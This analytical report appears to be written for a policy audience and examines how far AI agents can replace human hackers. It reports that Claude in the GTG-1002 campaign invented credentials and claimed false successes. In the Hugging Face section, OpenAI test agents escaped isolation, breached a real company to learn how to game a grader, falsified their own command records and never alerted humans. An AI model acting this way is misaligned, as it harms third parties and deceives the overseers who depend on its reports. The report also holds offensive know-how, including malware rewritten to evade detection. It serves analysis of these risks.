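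Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An agent mostly saves the operator's time, since these attacks are not especially fast.

A mistake in the router's setup let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to correct this and to test models from both outside and inside the network. The mistake makes the test less useful for measuring how well an agent breaks in, but not necessarily less realistic, because real networks contain mistakes too. For example, AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform and found an error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

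Zero Energy had endpoint protection, which is software on each computer that detects and blocks suspicious activity, but no security team to investigate what it detected. AISI had also turned off some of Windows's built-in protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network was small and didn't use cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, note that the leading endpoint protection products now include AI components that make their own decisions, so an agent that gets past one product may not get past another.

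Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Both points matter for a state choosing targets, because a large bank may have people watching its network day and night, while Rob Lee of Dragos says many American water utilities will probably never look for intruders. The first row of the table may be roughly accurate for an attacker inside one of those utilities.

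### Adding live defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues included defenders who act during the attack, which AISI's ranges lack. These defenders were also AI agents. Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for an hour each, first with no defense and then with defending agents in different positions.

| Defense | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
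| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| An agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

With Opus 4.6 as the defender, the last kind of defense cost only $2.81 on the small network and $1.31 on the large one. Guarding a single machine made little difference, because the attacker found another with the same weakness.

But these defenders had large advantages. They mostly won by locking down the machines before the attacker had established itself. On the large network they made every server unreachable, which a company that needs its servers to do business could not do for long. The defenders also had control of the machines they protected, which a real company might be reluctant to give an AI agent. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for Cyber Ranges, which supplied some of the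 other networks in the study. Both companies could benefit from demand for this kind of test.

The results were less one-sided on two networks built for professional and military exercises, where the defenders had the administrators' passwords and a half-hour head start. On one network, the attacker took all 16 machines when unopposed but none against a defender. On the other, which simulated a technology company, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines it took by 45 percent.

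A smaller model noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did but defended the technology company much worse. It failed to change the stolen passwords, locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defense. An alarm therefore doesn't always end an operation, and the formula above underestimates the attacker's chances when the defenders respond badly.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) argues that defending agents are also harder to deploy than attacking ones. One person can start using an attacking agent with little equipment, but an organization has to connect a defending agent to all its systems, test it and get many people to agree to use it. Defenses that worked in the simulations may therefore take much longer to reach real companies than the attacks do.

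### Staying hidden

Most of the tests measure whether an agent reaches its goal, not whether anyone would have noticed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NCSC found that the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, and were weak at managing several processes at once. Some of the noise may come from tests that don't penalize models for raising an alarm. The security company Irregular includes evasion tasks in one of its three sets of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three sets, so the NCSC's finding may already be out of date.

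A faster model can be more likely to finish an attack unnoticed, even if each of its actions is just as easy to detect. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing an agent in each hour it spends on the network. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, then has about a 45 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. At GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours, the chance is about 11 percent.

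Speed doesn't help an intruder who has to stay for years, as Volt Typhoon did. An intruder with a 1 percent chance of being noticed each day has about a 5 percent chance of staying hidden for 300 days. To stay hidden, an agent has to do very little for long periods, adapt when the network's owner replaces equipment, and never make a conspicuous mistake. Tests that last hours or a couple of days can't show whether an agent can do this, and the results of a year-long test would be out of date by the time it ended.

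Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army's Cyber Institute judge that current agents still fall short of what real operations require. They base this on expert discussion and a review of other research, not a new experiment, and Zero Energy weakens their conclusion somewhat. But nobody has yet published a test that contradicts it for long, stealthy operations against closely monitored networks.

### Machinery

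AISI has a separate range for industrial control systems, called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network and didn't complete the range, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack machinery. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

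An agent can therefore get through a simulated industrial attack at least sometimes. Causing a chosen physical effect at a real site is harder because industrial sites differ much more than office networks do. Two power stations may use controllers from different makers and decades, connected in ways that only the local engineers remember. An attacker has to know which device controls which machine, how that machine will respond to a different command, and which safety systems or workers will step in. Administrative control of the network doesn't reveal most of this.

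*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions at such sites that security researchers tend to leave out of their experiments, including old equipment, a mix of office and industrial systems, continuous operation and processes in which timing affects safety. The paper is mainly about defenders' use of AI, but an attacker's agent would face the same conditions. It would also have fewer ways to check its understanding, since it couldn't ask the engineers or inspect the machinery.

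Repeated attempts are also less useful at a real plant than on a cyber range, where an agent can send a wrong command, see what happens and start again. At a plant, the same mistake might trigger an automatic shutdown and bring engineers to investigate. Attackers can reduce this risk by practicing on a copy of the machinery, as Stuxnet's makers did.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a complete offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. Suppose an attack on a power station takes one person three months, or 480 hours, and only 20 of those hours are live work on the network. An agent that did all the live work would save about 4 percent of the person's time. If agents also did half of the remaining 460 hours of work, people would have 230 hours left, a little less than half the original total.

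Agents could plausibly do much of that other work. They can read stolen manuals and wiring plans faster than an engineer can, and help build a software model of the plant for testing an attack. But the documents may be out of date, and the model will be inaccurate if the measurements behind it are. Attackers would also have to repeat much of the work for each new site, so the labor per target would fall more slowly than it does for office networks, where many companies use the same software.

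## GTG-1002: an espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organizations' networks. The company spent ten days tracing the activity and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

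GTG-1002's professional hackers sent AI agents into real organizations' networks and supervised them, so the campaign is better evidence of how people and AI divide the work in practice than tests on cyber ranges are. The main weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see what the group did with Claude but not what its members did elsewhere.

### Who did what

The group first built a framework, software that started copies of Claude, gave them tasks, connected them to hacking tools and tracked their progress over several days. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the framework the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The hacking tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers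 also use.

Once the framework existed, an operator entered a target and Claude started work.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organizations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and listed possible weaknesses | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
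| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorized access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Records and handoff | Documented the operation as it went along | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

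Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

If every target needed six decisions of 20 minutes each, 30 targets would take 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's time. Operation Glowing Symphony spent about eight weeks in formal review. The comparison is rough, because Glowing Symphony destroyed data and GTG-1002 only stole it, and a Chinese official may have approved the target list beforehand, out of Anthropic's sight. But once the campaign was running, the operator could apparently give approval in minutes.

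Claude was most independent when it handled stolen data. At one technology company, it queried the databases, picked out proprietary information and ranked it for the operators. If the group was as short of analysts as i-Soon seems to have been, automating this work may have saved it more scarce labor than automating the break-ins did.

The group's working hours suggest that people still limited the pace. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. That is about 45 of the 168 hours in a week. If the agents could have worked safely unsupervised, the group could have run them nearly four times as long. It may not have wanted more data, or it may have needed someone at a desk to check results and restart whatever had failed.

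### Invented credentials

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. In a statement for a congressional hearing in December 2025, Anthropic's Logan Graham added that Claude had sometimes claimed success when it had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The group therefore had to check every result Claude claimed.

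Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. A false password fails as soon as someone tries it, although the failed login may alert the network's owner. It takes longer to find out that a supposedly secret document is on the victim's public website, and the person checking has to know something about the subject. If Claude wrongly files a valuable document as worthless, probably nobody will look at it again.

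Anthropic considers the false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may be smaller now, because the campaign took place about seven months before any model completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. But Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for the campaign, so it is hard to measure how much newer models have improved.

### What the 80 to 90 percent figure implies

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. If people still do the other 10 to 20 percent, Amdahl's law limits the gain to five times (1/0.2) to ten times (1/0.1), however fast the agents are. A group with plenty of targets could therefore carry out at most five to ten times as many operations per person as before.

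Two Anthropic employees have made similar estimates. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, on a preliminary estimate, Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Klein also thought the work would have taken about ten people. They were probably drawing on the same analysis, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The tenfold limit depends on what the percentage measures. In a written statement, Graham describes it as a share of the campaign's tasks, and some tasks take much longer than others. Suppose a campaign has 100 tasks, and Claude does 85 and people do 15. If each of Claude's tasks would have taken a person one hour and each human task takes four, people still work 60 of the original 145 hours, and the gain is about 2.4 times. If the human tasks are instead ten-minute approvals, people work 2.5 of the original 87.5 hours, and the gain is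 35 times. Five to ten times is therefore an upper limit only if the human share of the hours is at least as large as the human share of the tasks.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller gain, although the short approvals in Anthropic's examples suggest a larger one. Anthropic based its estimate on the tempo, volume and pattern of activity it saw in Claude. It could not measure the time people spent on work outside Claude, such as building the framework, maintaining servers or reading stolen documents. Checking Claude's results also adds work that a team of trusted human hackers would mostly avoid.

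These extra hours quickly reduce the gain, as an invented example shows. An operation takes 200 hours by hand, and people still do 20 of those hours themselves. Checking Claude's work on the other 180 takes a tenth as long as doing it, or 18 hours, and people redo 5 percent of it, which takes another nine. The framework takes 1,000 hours to build.

| Human work included | Hours per target | Gain |
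|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 percent that stays human | 20 | 10 times |
| Checking as well | 38 | 5.3 times |
| Checking and redoing bad work | 47 | 4.3 times |
| All of this and the framework, used on 30 targets | 80 | 2.5 times |
| All of this and the framework, used on 300 targets | 50 | 4 times |

A group can reuse the framework, so the effort of building it per target falls with each new target. This favors programs like China's that attack many organizations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 built for itself. Later attackers may therefore not have to build their own.

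AI may increase attempted break-ins more than successful ones. Most of GTG-1002's attempts failed, and Anthropic has not estimated how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into.

### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same intruders have been in their networks. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf and defenders could already detect them. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a hacker called djnn, who objected that readers could verify very little of the account.

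Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Some outsiders have therefore been able to check, but they have not publicly settled the matter. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attacks, describes the group's link to China only as likely. The entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

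The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic won't publish. Klein said the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would want. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, the campaign fits the way China's many hacking businesses work, which is to attack widely and then sell what they find. i-Soon worked that way, so a contractor is at least a plausible culprit.

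Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. This is the most important objection to any estimate of how much labor Claude saved. Anthropic emphasizes that Claude made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, which no human could match. (Its summary first claimed thousands per second, and the company corrected this the next day.) But ordinary scanning software also works faster than any human, so the request rate alone doesn't show that Claude replaced skilled people.

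The stronger evidence is that Claude chose what to do with the results. A scanner can list a thousand open services, but an operator normally has to decide which to attack and with what tools. If Anthropic's stage-by-stage account is accurate, Claude made many of these choices between human approvals.

AI-assisted hacking was already known. A month earlier, OpenAI and the security company Volexity had both reported that suspected Chinese groups were using AI models, according to The Stack. Most attackers have used AI for less of the work than GTG-1002 did. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and about two-thirds of them used AI to make tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). If a person still has to operate the tool, AI saves time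 for the developer but not for the operator.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has the same commercial interest here as in its claims about Mythos Preview, but LeCun wasn't neutral either, since Meta was a leading publisher of open models. Anthropic also disclosed that state hackers had misused its product and that most of their attacks had failed, which doesn't help it sell the product.

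Others wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. It seems more likely that they chose Claude Code because it was good at the job and easy to get. Anthropic has since caught several other groups using Claude, including suspected Russian spies, and they can't all have wanted to be caught.

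On balance, Anthropic's central claim, that agents did most of the technical steps in a few real intrusions, is credible. The 80 to 90 percent figure is less reliable because nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

### A less skilled attacker with the same kind of help

GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group, so its results don't show how much AI can help less skilled attackers. A case from early 2026 offers better evidence. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker apparently wanted money and had no known link to a state.

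That is about 15 devices a day, but each was fairly easy to enter. The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. At several organizations, the attacker then took over the system that manages every employee's account and went after backups, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

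The attacker used at least two commercial AI services at every stage, to write tools, plan attacks and suggest what to do inside particular networks. AWS thinks the same campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is probably true of the tools, which looked like the work of a whole development team. It is less clearly true of the 600 break-ins, because criminals were trying common passwords on thousands of machines long before AI models could help them.

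The attacker gave up on better-defended targets and moved on to easier ones. AWS read the attacker's notes, which were on a publicly accessible server, and found repeated failures. Owners had fixed the flaws the attacker tried to use or closed off the services involved. The notes described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". The AI's commands were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't repair a failed exploit or think of another approach.

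AWS rates the operation as broad in scale but shallow in its depth inside networks. AI evidently didn't make up for the missing expertise, at least with the services this attacker used and how they used them. An agent acting directly on the network might have adapted better than a person following an AI's plan, as RAND's agents did on challenges where people using chatbots had struggled.

### Breadth and depth

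AI can help an attacker hit more targets at once (breadth) or get further into a difficult network (depth). GTG-1002 and the FortiGate attacker both clearly gained breadth.

| | GTG-1002 | FortiGate attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30 chosen organizations | Any firewall with a weak password |
| Skill without AI | High | Low to medium |
| Role of AI | Carried out most steps itself | Wrote tools and plans, mostly for a person to use |
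| Result | A handful of break-ins | More than 600 devices, several networks taken over |
| Against strong defenses | Most attempts failed, for reasons Anthropic did not publish | Gave up and moved on |

The evidence that AI helped attackers get deeper into networks is weaker. Claude got far into the networks of some of GTG-1002's victims, but skilled people had built its framework and approved its main steps, and they could presumably have done the same work more slowly. The FortiGate case fits well with Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion that AI increases the number of attacks on existing security gaps but does not yet get attackers into organizations whose basic security is sound.

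Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* also treats GTG-1002 as an early experiment. The paper reserves the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could replace roughly tens of experienced hackers working for several months. Even if Claude did the work of ten people, it fell well short of that standard, and it still needed a person's approval at each important step. According to the paper, highly autonomous agents could be technically feasible before 2030 and would greatly ease the shortage of skilled operators.

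Several cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 suggest that AI agents are getting better at working deep inside a victim's systems. In one, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The agents apparently coped with systems that the criminals often didn't understand. But most of the break-ins began with stolen credentials, so the cases are better evidence of what agents can do once inside than of whether they can get past good defenses.

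A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, came closer to showing that. At least two of its operators were undergraduates. Its agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock, even when the operators were away, and one of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws. Its agents scouted governments and companies in many countries, but the operators focused their hands-on work on victims inside China, so they evidently still had to choose where to spend their time.

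The case most relevant to the war in Ukraine is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European governments. When a security product detected its malware, the group's AI agents rewrote and retested the malware until the product no longer detected it. The operator intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions. Russia seems to have replaced its tools too slowly in 2022, and agents like these could directly relieve that shortage. So far, Anthropic has described the group using them only to spy. A destructive attack needs access to the right systems as well as working malware.

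## The Hugging Face attack: hundreds of agents at once

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike GTG-1002's agents, they had no human operators. Nobody had ordered the attack, and no state was involved. But the incident offers unusually detailed evidence on whether large numbers of agents can work together against a real target, which matters to a state short of operators.

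Much of that detail comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They took no payment, but OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

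### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days.

| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
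| 7 | OpenAI begins launching the agents |
| 8, about 23:00 | One agent starts what becomes the main message board |
| 10, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11, about 04:40 | The same agent manages to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on the company's servers |
| 12, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same moment |
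| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

The attack on Hugging Face's servers lasted a little over two days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. They spread through much of the company's infrastructure and reached private code repositories and several private database records. One agent found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but did not do so because of the ethical risk. The agents apparently had enough access to do real damage, though none is known to have tried.

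Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack. Its agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May, and on July 4 they generated so much traffic that an internal system failed. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and erased the agents' old messages, but restarted the tests on July 7. The new agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

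### What the agents were looking for

METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers, as early accounts had assumed. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they thought an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would reveal how to fool the grader.

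METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scoring system, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap because another agent's transcript might contain clues about both the scoring system and solutions.

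In the transcripts METR read, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion that the agents may not have regarded their work as cheating. Even so, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board before the attack began soon joined in, and none tried to alert a human.

The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test had no grader that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

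### How the agents divided the work

Agents gave each other assignments, much as people in an organization do. One coordinator gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had done work that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned agents to separate "lanes".

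No one had designed this organization, though one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. A state might therefore need fewer people to divide up the work than one would expect from the number of agents. It would still have to choose the aim and notice if the agents began pursuing a different one.

The agents also developed rules for shared files and equipment. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to wait, or veto a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, so another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file from its own copy. But the rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, took their silence for consent and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing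 their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them.

Together, the agents could run experiments that one agent could not. For example, to find out what happened after an answer was submitted, one of them had to submit an answer, which ended its run. Some agents persuaded others with little computing budget left to take the risk and arrange for the results to reach the board. Several of these experiments ended the volunteer's run but gave the other agents useful information.

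A state could use copies of an agent in the same way. Losing one copy would set the state back little, whereas losing a human operator's access may waste months of work. But this advantage is smaller in a real operation, where one failed experiment can alert the defenders to all the agents.

### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

Agents often duplicated each other's work, but METR doesn't estimate how often. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. At least three found ways to falsify the record of their own commands before another agent published a method that spread. METR suspects this method spread because it came with documentation and easy-to-use code.

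Useful discoveries could spread quickly among the agents. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's server, and another repeated and shared the method, the proportion of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within hours. A human organization would have trouble reassigning hundreds of people that fast, let alone teaching them the technical details.

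But keeping everyone informed takes more work as a group grows. If every agent read every message, then

messages read = number of agents × messages written

If each of the 1,200 agents had read all of the roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files, that would have been about 76 million readings. Doubling the number of agents would quadruple the total if each wrote as much as before. The agents didn't read everything, and the inventor of one of the mailboxes wanted to avoid searching an enormous common list. Dividing messages among mailboxes reduces reading but makes it easier to miss something useful.

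Mistakes spread too. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a grader that did not exist. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and they had relied on the same published description of the test. Adding more copies did not add a different point of view that might have exposed the error. The agents did correct some other mistakes when new evidence contradicted them, such as a false theory about why their machines kept restarting.

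### Did more agents bring more progress?

METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This is plausible, especially for the experiments that ended an agent's run. But METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze the evidence, and they warn that its analysis may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

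The timing of the attack doesn't show how much the extra agents helped. The agents took about 19 hours to get from working credentials to reading files on the server, and about 11 more to run code there. Far more agents worked on the second step, but it was not dramatically faster. That step may have been much harder, in which case the extra agents could have helped a great deal. Or progress may have depended on one difficult discovery that most of the agents could not make.

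To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give the same target to one agent and to groups of different sizes. They could then calculate

efficiency = time for one agent / (number of agents × time for the group)

If one agent needed 100 days and 700 agents needed two, for example, the group would work 50 times as fast but only about 7 percent as efficiently. A state might accept this waste to finish before the defenders reacted. If it had many targets and plenty of time, it would do better to give each agent or small team a separate target.

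Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, finds no comparable human-paced baseline and no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, which shows how active the agents were but not how long a skilled human team would have needed to get the same access. A human team might have needed far fewer actions, and would probably have stopped once it found what it wanted.

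The attack slowed sharply after many agents stopped on July 12, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped but suspects something outside their control ended their runs. The remaining agents might have recovered if they had found anything useful, so the slowdown doesn't show whether such a group can continue without its coordinators.

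### Computing power and money

A program that uses agents instead of operators needs computers to run them. OpenAI withheld the agents' computing budgets, so outsiders can't calculate what the attack cost. For illustration, AISI paid $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6. If each of the 700 agents had used that many tokens at that price, the total would have been about $60,000, far less than it costs to train one American ION. Most governments could afford even ten times as much.

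The investigation may have cost more than this. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, mostly because the transcripts were too long for people to read. A government might have to spend a similar amount to find out what its own agents had done.

An attacker that can't use a commercial service has to run the model itself. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a system able to run long hacking campaigns without people might need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100s, chips widely used to run AI models, and a similar number of virtual machines for the agents to work on. It would also need a network to conceal where its traffic came from.

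If renting one H100 costs $3 an hour, running 200 of them continuously for 30 days would cost $432,000, slightly more than the Army pays to replace one ION. The system would also need storage, maintenance and replacements for any servers that defenders or hosting companies shut down. Ee and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. At that rate, a job that needs 200 chips now would need about 22 to 50 in two years.

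Money is therefore a weak limit on a state that wants a few hundred agents, though a lack of it could still stop a small criminal group. A state that wanted hundreds of thousands of agents might run short of chips or electricity before money, especially if it also wanted those resources for other work.

### Access to models and infrastructure

Even an attacker with enough money may not have access to the best models. An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI has since deactivated, encrypted and restricted it. Providers can also ban customers, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, or limit how quickly customers can use a model.

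Such speed limits matter more when a customer runs many agents:

agents running at once = tokens allowed per minute / tokens each agent uses per minute

OpenAI first allowed METR's researchers 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and then 400 million. If each agent used 100,000 tokens a minute, the first limit would allow 400 agents at once and the last would allow 4,000. An attacker could get around one account's limit by spreading the work over many accounts, but the provider would then have more accounts to notice.

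Open-weight models avoid this dependence. After the attack, commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyze the intruders' commands, according to Siddik, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Attackers can also run such models themselves if they accept a somewhat less capable model and pay for the machines.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to pay for or build any of this, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and used somebody else's cloud machine. A state could likewise save money by stealing computing power, but the owner might notice the extra load and cut off all the agents that depended on it.

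### The risk of discovery

Using more agents makes an operation easier to discover, just as having more victims does. The July 4 outage is an example of agents attracting attention simply by being so active.

This matters less for an attacker that needs access only briefly. The agents had about two days inside Hugging Face, enough to copy private data and perhaps destroy some of it. A group like Volt Typhoon, which wants access for years, would gain little from sending hundreds of agents into one utility. It might do better to put one quiet agent in each of hundreds of utilities, as long as the agents did not share tools or servers that could expose them all.

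### Thirty thousand agents and the people to watch them

A leading AI company can run far more than a few hundred agents. Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 at once on an internal platform in 2026, more than 40 times the number that attacked Hugging Face. If those 30,000 agents ran around the clock for a week, they would work about 5 million hours, compared with 2.4 million for the Pentagon's 61,000 cyber personnel working 40 hours each.

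The comparison shows that a government with access to a large company's computing power could have far more agents than trained operators. But an agent may not accomplish as much in an hour as a skilled operator, and running agents on a company's own platform is much easier than running them inside hostile networks. The Pentagon's total also includes many people who don't carry out attacks.

A state would then need people to supervise the agents. The agents in the OpenAI test wrote 63,000 messages in 121 hours, or about five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 175 hours, so one person could not have kept up even without sleeping. Other AI agents could summarize the messages, but METR found that its own agents made mistakes and often overlooked the most important findings.

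If each of 30,000 agents needed ten minutes of human attention a day, supervising them would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. Many of these people would have to be skilled hackers to recognize when an agent was attacking the wrong target or pursuing the wrong aim. If the government gave each agent less attention, it would be more likely to learn of an unauthorized attack from the victim.
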